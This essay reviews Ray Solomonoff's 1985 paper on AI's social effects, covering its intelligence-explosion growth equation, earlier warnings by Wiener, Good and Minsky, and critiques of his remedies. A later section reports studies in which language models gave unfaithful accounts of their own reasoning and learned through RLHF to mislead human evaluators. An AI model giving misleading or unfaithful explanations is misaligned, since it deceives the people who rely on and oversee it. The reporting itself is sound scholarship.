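# Ray Solomonoff's 1985 concerns about the social effects of artificial intelligence

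## What had been said about AI and society before 1985

In the five-page paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence: Reflections on social effects* (1985), the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff tried to estimate when machines would match human scientists and what would then happen to society. He expected a century's worth of inventions in about a year, too fast for people to adjust, and proposed that the same machines could help by explaining the inventions and predicting the results of social action. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that learn, reason and solve problems, was then about thirty years old. Several of its founders had already written about what it might do to society, including some of the fears and proposals that later appeared in Solomonoff's paper.

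### Ray Solomonoff

Solomonoff (1926–2009) grew up in Cleveland, the son of Russian Jewish immigrants, and studied physics at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him probability. In the summer of 1956 he attended the Dartmouth workshop in New Hampshire, for which the mathematician John McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence". His wife, Grace Solomonoff, lists him in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* as one of only three people who stayed for all eight weeks. In 1960 he published algorithmic probability, a general method of prediction. It bases its forecast on every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length. Simple explanations therefore count the most, but none that fits the data is excluded. The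 American government funded his research only for a few years around that time. He worked mostly alone, and in 1970 he set up a one-man company, Oxbridge Research, whose address appears on the 1985 paper.

Ray Solomonoff's worry about AI may go back to his student days, though the evidence is thin. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Grace Solomonoff writes that in his junior year at Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. (Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was the usual heading for work on thinking machines before 1956.) Her earlier version of the biography, *Events Foreseen* (2020), says that in about 1950 he tried and failed to gather a group of scientists interested in thinking machines. Neither that version nor an undated version of *Ray Solomonoff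 and the New Probability* mentions dangers.

All three may describe one episode, since Solomonoff entered Chicago in 1946 and graduated in 1951. But Grace Solomonoff neither quotes the call nor cites a document for it, and no copy seems to be in print. She does quote a 1950 letter in which he calls cybernetics his chief scientific interest and describes a design for a thinking machine that did not work out. The word "dangers" therefore depends on her 2026 account, written about 75 years after the event. In the same passage, she adds that people are hearing the call only now that large AI models have arrived. She had known him since 1969, though, and may be passing on what he told her. His concern in later life is better documented, since he told Dartmouth's college newspaper at a fiftieth-anniversary conference there in 2006 that he often thought about a dark side of technology that could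 make weapons easier to produce.

### Machines that act too fast

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave the field its name, had been predicting social consequences of automation since the 1940s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a belief he often encountered among the public, that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position according to which past games had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

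Wiener's main point was that people may be too slow to correct a machine. He granted that they may in principle be able to understand everything it does, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when criticism is no use. A driver may hit the wall before he senses the need to brake. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but still fall over, because they get no signals about where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

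The bottle factory also does exactly what its owner asked for. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales and horror stories that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's modern example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices the nation's survival. He wrote that if nobody can step in once the action has started, "we had better be quite sure" that the machine's purpose is the one we really desire. Later writers call this failure misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

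Near the end, Wiener thought about science itself, which he said moves so slowly that fifty years in its development are like a day in a person's life. An individual scientist sees only a small part of it and can hardly check whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener also warned against the "naive assumption" that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. His concern is close to Solomonoff's, except that Solomonoff expected science to move too fast for anyone to keep up, rather than too slowly.

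### Good's explosion and Good's deadline

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave a reason why science might speed up like that. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which people handed all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer needed to work. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

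Good returned to the subject in a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence, and in 1965 gave the argument its best-known form in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

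Good's argument is logically hard to fault if one accepts the definition, but it does not establish how fast the explosion would be. Each improvement might be small or take years, which would make the explosion slow. Solomonoff's paper replaced Good's verbal argument with a growth equation.

In 1970 Good hoped that by 1980 the implications and the safeguards would "have been thoroughly discussed", and he argued for an association to discuss them. Nobody had founded one by 1985. In 1982 Good sketched a safeguard in which a machine would be given many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, and discussions of ethics, and would form general theories detailed enough to apply in most realistic situations.

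### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

AI researchers held one discussion of the kind Good wanted, and his 1965 paper was on the reading list. In June 1972, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to talk about threats to humanity from machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised it. He had worked closely with Good at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. Nine of the ten men worked in AI research or for firms such as IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

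Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of what they discussed. They feared that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. They pictured automatic networks running cities with no regard for human values, and computers helping "political megalomaniacs". They thought a democracy might turn tyrannical if it had better means of detecting, persuading and coercing its citizens. Green also listed cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Michie used a questionnaire, on the first day and again on the last, to ask when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

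They then put the matter off. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". In the conclusion they all signed, they acknowledged a widening range of important social consequences and asked for more time for machine intelligence to develop, but did not commit anyone to action.

Powell calls the plea that 1972 was too early disingenuous, and people who had just filled in a form about a machine takeover were indeed already speculating. The evidence about motives is more mixed. Michie knew that a report by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to steer British research money away from his kind of work, and between April 1971 and the meeting his agenda grew from threats alone to threats and benefits. Powell links the two largely on the basis of timing. McCarthy wrote in his planned speech that with AI "we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". Anyone who believed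 that had a sincere reason to wait for the better advice that machines would give.

Green's outline puts the same idea in practical form. It proposes research on programs that understand other programs, as an answer to loss of control, and using computers to check new policy proposals. The two remedies Solomonoff offered in 1985, machines that explain and machines that predict, therefore resembled proposals from thirteen years earlier, whether or not he knew of them.

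Michie tried to reconvene the group in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find the money and the participants. The best-known criticism from within the field came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he condemned AI researchers for not asking what their work did to humanity. McCarthy and Michie both defended their discipline in reviews of the book.

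### Jobs and wishes

In 1984, the year before Solomonoff's paper, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, but they depend on those jobs for income. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence, but he did not discuss how this would affect wages.

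Marvin Minsky of MIT, a close friend of Solomonoff's since the early 1950s, warned in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names* that it is always dangerous to give up the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will come true. The more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, he wrote, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may discover that it has misread our goals only when it is too late to turn back. Like Wiener, he cited the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. But Wiener wrote as if people have a definite purpose and may fail to convey it to the machine, whereas Minsky doubted that they have one, because human goals are themselves ambiguous. If he was right, more careful instructions will not solve the problem. He saw the gravest risk in programs that make themselves steadily more powerful, where "the slightest accident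 of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

Wiener, Good and Minsky worried most about controlling the machine. Solomonoff largely took control for granted and asked what would happen to a society whose machines did their scientific work well.

### The field in 1985

AI was commercially successful in 1985, but Solomonoff thought its researchers were putting their effort in the wrong place. The best-known products were expert systems, programs that hold many facts and rules about one narrow field, such as chemistry or medical diagnosis, and apply them much as a specialist would explain his own reasoning. They were useful only within that field, and past a certain size their rules began to interact in ways that nobody could keep track of. Solomonoff complained that their commercial success had "lured many bright graduate students away from general theory", by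 which he meant an account of problem solving that would cover learning, forming new concepts and the kinds of thinking people call creative.

Solomonoff could name only a few promising efforts. One was Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had done well in several problem areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for improving itself. Others were a study by Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon of how scientists discover laws, Minsky's still unpublished *The Society of Mind*, and his own work on how to order a machine's training problems.

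The most ambitious effort to use expert systems was Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which the government had launched in 1982. Solomonoff described the plan as putting many expert systems into one very large, very fast computer. He conceded that this might produce something that superficially resembled a machine of near-human ability. But he had doubts because, in his view, expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, while the unconscious mind does much of the more interesting work and may do it quite differently.

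Probability, Solomonoff's subject, was also out of fashion. In 1984, on a panel at an American AI conference in Austin, everyone except Judea Pearl agreed that probability was a misguided or inadequate way for a machine to represent uncertainty. Angry dissenters responded with a workshop in 1985, and Grace Solomonoff recalls that her husband called it a "guerrilla workshop". His paper there dealt with the order in which a machine should try possible solutions. It should divide the time each solution takes to test by that solution's probability of success, and start with the smallest result.

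The paper on social effects went to a different audience. The management journal *Human Systems Management* published it in June 1985 (volume 5, number 2, pages 149–153), in a special issue on artificial intelligence guest-edited by R. K. Lindsay. The author's note describes Solomonoff as "a principal scientist at Oxbridge Research", a company where he was the only staff member. Most of the five pages describe the stages he expected AI to pass through and when he expected them, and the argument about society takes up the last page.

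## The 1985 warning: a century of inventions in a year

Solomonoff divided the development of AI into seven milestones, A to G. A was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. B would be a general theory of problem solving, C a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D a machine that could read almost any English text and store what it learned in a form that helped it solve problems. His warning about society depends on the last three. E is a machine with about the general problem-solving ability of a person in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and G is one with many times that capacity.

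He was openly vague about the early dates. B might take anything from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years later. His forty-year estimate depends on the price of hardware, but he called B, the missing theory, "the most critical bottleneck". *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) is therefore only partly right to count him among those who argued that cheap hardware would come first and that the software would probably follow within two decades.

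### From one machine to ten thousand

Training the first Milestone E machine would cost a great deal, but training the second would cost very little, because its makers could copy the first one's memory into it. The remaining cost was hardware. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the processing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985, and he expected the price to keep halving about every four years. It would fall to several hundred thousand dollars after twenty years and about ten thousand after forty.

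Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science. Ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would therefore roughly match them, and building that many should not take much more than ten years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, all working on computer science, the price of computing would halve every two years instead of every four. The same budget would then buy more artificial scientists, who would shorten the halving time again. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer one, Solomonoff's version works even if no single machine is cleverer than a person, because the same money keeps buying more machines.

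### The growth equation

Solomonoff put this into an equation with five symbols:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It is 1 at the start.
- *t* is the time in years from the start.
- *x* is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It is also 1 at the start.
- *R* is the rate of spending on machines. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.
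- *A* is a constant that links the number of researchers to the speed at which computing gets cheaper.

He made two assumptions. The community grows at the rate of spending times what a dollar buys, so dc/dt = Rx. And computing improves, in percentage terms, at a rate proportional to the size of the community, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac. A community that stayed at its original size would double *x* every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Together the two assumptions give

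dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The equation contains a square because more researchers make the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing adds researchers faster. Each doubling of *c* takes about half as long as the one before, whereas if growth were proportional to *c*, every doubling would take the same time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Solomonoff called the moment when *c* becomes infinite the "infinity point".

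Solomonoff set his main case forty years ahead, when a community of ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost 100 million dollars. Someone spending ten million dollars a year would buy a tenth of a community annually at starting prices, so *R* is 0.1. The paper gives the time to the infinity point as 11.11 years, though solving the equation exactly gives 11.0. With ten times the spending, the time is 4.62 years, and with a tenth of the spending, it is 21.51. Since a hundredfold difference in budget changes the wait by less than a factor of five, a government that limited spending on the machines would delay the infinity point less than it might expect.

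Solomonoff did not expect an infinite community. He wrote that an infinity in a scientific equation usually means the equation stops being valid nearby. The weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which it had done only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could see new technologies that would bring several more factors of ten, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He concluded that "infinity is a bit high" but that the community would very likely grow by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, which would be Milestone G.

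Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity, a later name for a point at which technical progress becomes explosively fast. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defends such models much as Solomonoff did, noting that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which mark the limits of the theories without discrediting them elsewhere. Sandberg thinks a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits ordinary growth in the past and present than on whether it contains infinities. Solomonoff had little evidence of such a fit. He had a trend for the price of computing, but no data showing that more researchers make the price fall faster.

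### How much warning society would get

The table gives the solution of the equation for *R* = 0.1. These are calculations from the equation, and Solomonoff did not print them.

| Size of the research community (*c*) | Years from the start | Time for computing costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15 days |
| infinite | 11.0 | none |

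For the first five years, little would look alarming. By the time the community had doubled, a dollar would buy about 3.6 times as much computing as at the start, compared with 2.5 times under the old trend. Nearly ten of the eleven years would pass before the community reached ten times its original size. The next tenfold rise would take about a year, and the equation breaks down six weeks after that. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence in the growth figures would have roughly a year to act. It would have had other evidence, though, because Solomonoff's schedule places machines that read English and do a scientist's work more than a decade earlier.

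The last stretch is hard to believe because the right-hand column has a new generation of computers arriving every fifteen days, and nobody could design and build them that fast with anything like known factories. But the warning does not depend on such speeds. If the halving time could never fall below six months, the community would still reach 100 times its original size in a little under twelve years, and the rise from 10 to 100 would take about two years instead of one.

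### A hundred years in one

Solomonoff then asked how a scientific community 100 times as large as the existing one would affect society. He listed what the previous hundred years had brought: relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aircraft, rockets, space travel, nuclear power, fusion bombs, the laser and the large computer. He thought a person might need years to understand even one of them, and he asked readers to imagine that all of them had arrived in a single year. He expected "future shock" on that scale. Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock* had popularized the term for the disorientation people feel when change comes too fast to absorb.

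In the past, a new technology usually spread slowly enough for people to learn how it affected them and to adjust both the technology and their culture. Even then, they often used it badly. Solomonoff's example was nuclear energy. Its military use had been expensive and hard to control, and in his view had achieved neither military goals nor security. Nuclear power in the United States had cost much more than expected. People had many years to think about both, yet spent enormous amounts of money and labour for "relatively little of value".

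Many strategists would dispute the military half of this, since they credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. The example also complicates the argument, because if forty years were not enough to make good decisions about nuclear energy, speed cannot be the whole problem, and slowing technology down would not be enough to solve it. Solomonoff acknowledged that the problems themselves might be hard. This may be why he then looked for ways to make better decisions and never proposed a delay.

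The equation also falls short of supporting the social claim because it describes only the computer science community, whereas relativity, rockets and lasers came from science and engineering as a whole. Sandberg notes this limitation too, though he thinks such a rapid fall in computing costs could plausibly affect society profoundly. If the equation held until *c* reached 100, it would close much of this gap. A dollar would then buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, and one year's ten million dollars would buy machines equal to some 870 computer science communities, leaving plenty for physics and chemistry.

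### Do more researchers mean more inventions?

Solomonoff assumed that 100 times the research capacity would produce about 100 times the inventions. If, for illustration, the world's research effort had long grown by 5% a year, all past research would amount to about twenty years of work at the present rate, and a community 100 times as large would do five times that much in one year. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, a century of inventions in a year is an underestimate. But Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, by which the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the total investment. By that rule, the same year would yield about as many first-rate findings as the previous 36 years, which would still be a great shock, but about a third the size of the one Solomonoff described.

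His own figures give another reason for doubt. Computer science grew from a handful of people in the early 1950s to several thousand in 1985. If more researchers shorten the halving time, it should have fallen a great deal over those years, yet Solomonoff treated it as steady at about four years. Each improvement may have been harder to find than the last, so the field needed more people to keep the same pace. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who later popularized the singularity, doubted the underlying mathematics for a similar reason. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, he said it was difficult to justify a theory in which knowledge grows at a rate equal to its size raised to a power greater than one.

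Experiments also limit the speed of research. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, but astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction that the sun bends starlight. A hundred times as many physicists could not have made the eclipse happen sooner. Most of the other items on the list needed materials, test flights or industrial plants. Better theories and simulations can reduce the number of experiments, but the remaining ones still take as long as the physical processes involved.

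Mathematics has no such limit, and the acceleration there is already visible. In July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. According to Fortune (2026), others had verified the result by the next morning. A year earlier, models had for the first time solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A journalist writing in Quanta Magazine had expected AI to be useful to mathematicians only in certain niches, but concluded after months of reporting in late 2025 and early 2026 that fundamental change was on its way. This is good evidence for Solomonoff's view in a field where research consists of thinking, but it does not show how quickly a laboratory science would speed up.

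The last difficulty is duplicated effort. Artificial scientists are easy to copy, but ten thousand copies of one machine start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and may try the same ideas. Solomonoff answered this in the two afterthoughts printed with his paper, under a motto to the effect that two experts do better sharing a head than sharing a room. He argued that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one. They produce far more if they communicate very well, but human communication is slow because it is mostly verbal, and each scientist has poor access to ideas the other has not put into words. In one large machine, every part could reach every other part's ideas in full detail, so the machine's scientific output should grow much faster than its size.

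Solomonoff gave no measurements, though research on human society offers some support. Sandberg describes research on cities which found that measures of innovation per person rise with population. Evidence about cities cannot settle whether closely linked machines would gain in the same way or merely agree with each other faster.

The conclusion is less sensitive to all this than one might expect. Suppose duplication and rising difficulty are so severe that a community 100 times as large makes computing costs fall only ten times as fast. The equation, changed in this way, reaches its infinity point after about 18 years, and the last rise from 10 to 100 takes nearly four. (Solomonoff's other afterthought was that he might have underestimated the 1985 cost of a brain-sized computer by a factor of 3 to 10. At one halving every four years, that would delay everything by between 6 and 13 years.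 He thought the two afterthoughts roughly cancelled out.)

### Do inventions change society as fast as they appear?

Even if the inventions came in a year, people might take decades to adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the economic and social effects of AI will be slow for this reason. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review of their work in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and better AI does not remove most of them.

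Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In slides for a talk, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Microsoft has since found that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, as R&D World reported. That is quick growth for one quarter, but more than four-fifths of those people still did not use AI, and the figures do not measure how much people's work has changed.

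Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that faster work brings proportional benefits. In the *guide* they write that the tasks AI speeds up are seldom the ones that hold a job back, because earlier technologies have already made most of the available savings in those tasks. They add that in competitive fields such as law and scientific research, rivals use the gains to outdo one another, with little benefit to society. If they are right about science, a hundredfold increase in research might improve ordinary life by much less.

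*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers Narayanan and Kapoor part by part, including on slow diffusion, and invites criticism of its own account of labour and of how much current models help people work. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, made self-improvement a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their *guide* that a self-improving AI would still face external obstacles, such as regulation and institutions that are slow to reform. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve such self-improvement, as it does in Solomonoff's scenario.

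They also observed that the internet reached people gradually, as prices fell and connections improved, so people had years to decide whether and how to use it. New AI abilities reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and each person has to keep deciding what to do about them. This supports Solomonoff's concern, which was at least as much about understanding inventions as about using them. If inventions arrive a hundred times faster and society adopts them at its old speed, a backlog builds up, and someone has to choose from it without having had time to understand the inventions in it.

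Some inventions can also change society without being widely adopted. The fusion bomb changed world politics once two governments had it, whereas cars changed daily life only after millions of people had bought them. Slow adoption therefore protects society much less against inventions like the bomb than against those like the car, and Solomonoff's list contains both kinds.

### What the warning leaves out

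Solomonoff promised in his abstract to suggest ways for "the more effective utilization" of rapid technological growth. He saw the problem as how to use a surplus well, and he left out most of the harms people now associate with advanced AI.

Unemployment is the most surprising omission, since Solomonoff expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence. By his figures, the hardware for a machine with a scientist's abilities would cost about ten thousand dollars after forty years. Sandberg describes a later model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines at first complement human workers, then become cheap enough to replace them, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Other writers of the 1980s treated work as a central issue. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, surveyed the possible social issues as expert systems,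 robots and other applications moved from the laboratory into workplaces and markets.

The paper also does not warn of misalignment, which Wiener and Minsky had warned about. It does not warn of human extinction either, though Good had named it as a possible outcome and Solomonoff's list of inventions includes fusion bombs.

He also didn't mention the danger of someone using the machines to seize power, which the group at Villa Serbelloni had discussed in 1972. Yet his main case requires only ten million dollars a year for eleven years. Many companies and almost any government could afford that, and the first to do it would own a research community 100 times as large as everyone else's.

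## The 1985 remedies: machines that explain and machines that predict

Solomonoff wanted the machines that produced the inventions to explain them to people and to predict the results of social action.

### Explaining new technologies

Solomonoff expected Milestone B, the general theory of problem solving, to help people understand the human mind much better than they ever had. Presumably he thought machines built on such a theory could fit their explanations to the way people think. If a technology was still beyond human understanding, he wrote, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way".

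Taken literally, this rule would have kept some useful inventions out of medicine. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Solomonoff was writing about technologies that are "essentially un-understandable", which may exempt aspirin, but nobody in 1900 could have known that aspirin would eventually be understood. A more workable rule would require people to know what a technology does, how it fails and how to stop it, even if they do not know why it works. Doctors learned these things about ether and aspirin over years of use, and people would not have that time if a century of inventions arrived at once.

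Solomonoff also did not say who has to understand the inventions. If every citizen must, hardly any modern technology would qualify, since few people could explain how their phone works. If a few specialists are enough, everyone else has to trust them, as people already do with drugs and aircraft. Specialists could divide the inventions among themselves, but some inventions are dangerous mainly in combination. Solomonoff's list includes large rockets and fusion bombs, and someone who understood only one of them would not have foreseen that together they would make an intercontinental nuclear missile.

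The rule is hardest to keep when a rival ignores it. Suppose a machine designs an air-defence system that wins every simulated battle, and nobody can work out why. A government that refuses to use it may lose a war to one that does. Both governments could promise not to use such systems, but that promise would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors would have to judge whether engineers understand their own equipment. Solomonoff proposed no way to enforce the rule.

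### Checking a result and believing an explanation

People can sometimes check a result that they cannot follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians can now give such a proof to a proof checker, a program that accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, and so be confident that the theorem is true without fully understanding the proof. The quick verification of the Jacobian conjecture result in July 2026 also suggests that checking can keep up with machines in mathematics. But no program can check in this way whether a drug is safe or a tax will work, so people have to run experiments or trust the machine's answer.

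A machine's explanation may be clear but wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such accounts more systematically in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

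These results are only partly relevant to Solomonoff's remedy because they concern a model's explanations of its own thinking, whereas he wanted machines to explain technologies. An engineer, for example, can correctly explain why a bridge stands up without remembering how she came to design it.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF", a study presented in 2025 by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is more worrying for Solomonoff. They gave people a few minutes to judge each answer from a language model, before and after the model was trained to win human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. If people reward machines for explanations that feel clear, they may therefore get explanations that don't help them understand. A better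 test would be to ask people who have heard an explanation to predict what the technology will do in a case the explanation did not cover.

### Predicting the results of social action

Solomonoff conceded that understanding does not guarantee success. In his view, people had mostly chosen their courses of action "relatively blindly", guided more by what they wanted than by how likely different futures were. He thought predictions from very intelligent machines could help, but listed five limits on them.

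The first two are imperfect models and limited computing power. Solomonoff wrote that however long people look for a good model, they might find a much better one by looking a little longer. This also follows from algorithmic probability, his method of prediction. As Grace Solomonoff explains, some of the programs it considers can never be evaluated because it would take too long. A forecaster therefore never knows whether there is a better model still to be found.

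He expected much better models and much more computing power at Milestone G. But the flood of inventions would also arrive at Milestone G, so the best forecasts would come too late to help people prepare for it.

He also listed quantum mechanics, in which measuring a particle disturbs it, and said only that this limit somewhat resembles the way a published forecast changes events. He left out chaos, which is a more practical obstacle. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow until a detailed forecast is useless after about two weeks. Societies may be unpredictable in a similar way, in which case a faster computer would extend the forecast only a little.

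Another limit is bias. People can feed a predictor selected data until it gives the answer they want. Solomonoff thought this would matter less if the machine had independent access to all available information, but he warned that people can also bias the reply by accident, by how they define a question. For example, if a minister asks how many jobs a new factory will create, an accurate answer may leave out the jobs lost at older factories. Independent access is also dangerous, because a machine would predict people's behavior better if it had records of what they earn, read and say to one another. The researchers at Villa Serbelloni had feared in 1972 that governments would use such information against their citizens.

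### Forecasts that change what they predict

The remaining limit, which Solomonoff considered very important for social action, is that publishing a forecast can make it false. Such a forecast is a self-denying prediction. Suppose a city opens a bridge and announces what share of drivers will use it. Drivers dislike queues, so if the city forecasts *p*%, (80 − 0.6*p*)% of them use the bridge. If it announces 80%, only 32% come, and if it announces 20%, 68% come. The forecast is correct only if *p* = 80 − 0.6*p*, and the only solution is 50%.

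The city could find this number by trial and error. If it announced each day's actual use as the next day's forecast, the series would run 80, 32, 61, 44, 54 and so on, and settle at 50. This works because an extra point in the forecast drives away less than one point of traffic. If it drove away more than one, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a general version for machine learning. Under certain mathematical conditions, a model repeatedly retrained on new data settles down, provided people do not react to it too strongly.

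The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, disagreed, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. They showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing that plots the outcome against the forecast inside a square, with a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left side of the square to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

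Solomonoff was right that there may be no correct public prediction. This can happen when the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose that radio stations warn of queues whenever the forecast is that 50% or more of drivers will use a bridge. With the warning, only 20% use it, and without the warning, 80% do. Only a forecast of 20% or 80% could be correct, but announcing either one would lead to the other outcome.

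Economists have disagreed about how common such cases are. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) argued that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct alternative. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that real societies rarely react continuously. Much probably depends on whether people decide separately. The combined response of a million drivers with different levels of patience will be fairly smooth, but a group's response may jump if its members copy one another or all react to the same warning.

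Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can get around the jump by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the bridge example, the city could toss a coin each morning and announce either 50%, which brings 20% of drivers, or 49.9%, which brings 80%. Average use would then be 50%, so the forecasts would be right on average, though each day's forecast would be wrong by about 30 points.

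Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always learn to be right on average in this sense, however abruptly people react. But this takes many trials, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many. Drivers provide a new trial every day, but most decisions about a new technology happen only once.

He also proved that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose a strike happens half the time if the forecast is 50%, always if the forecast is higher, and never if it is lower. A forecaster who always announced 50% would be right on average but would give no useful information. A forecast of 0% or 100% would come true every time.

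The city could also announce that 80% of drivers would use the bridge if nobody had published a forecast. Unlike an ordinary forecast, this statement stays true however drivers react to it. Drivers can't learn from it how long the queue will be, but a government choosing between policies may find it more useful.

### Who chooses between two correct forecasts?

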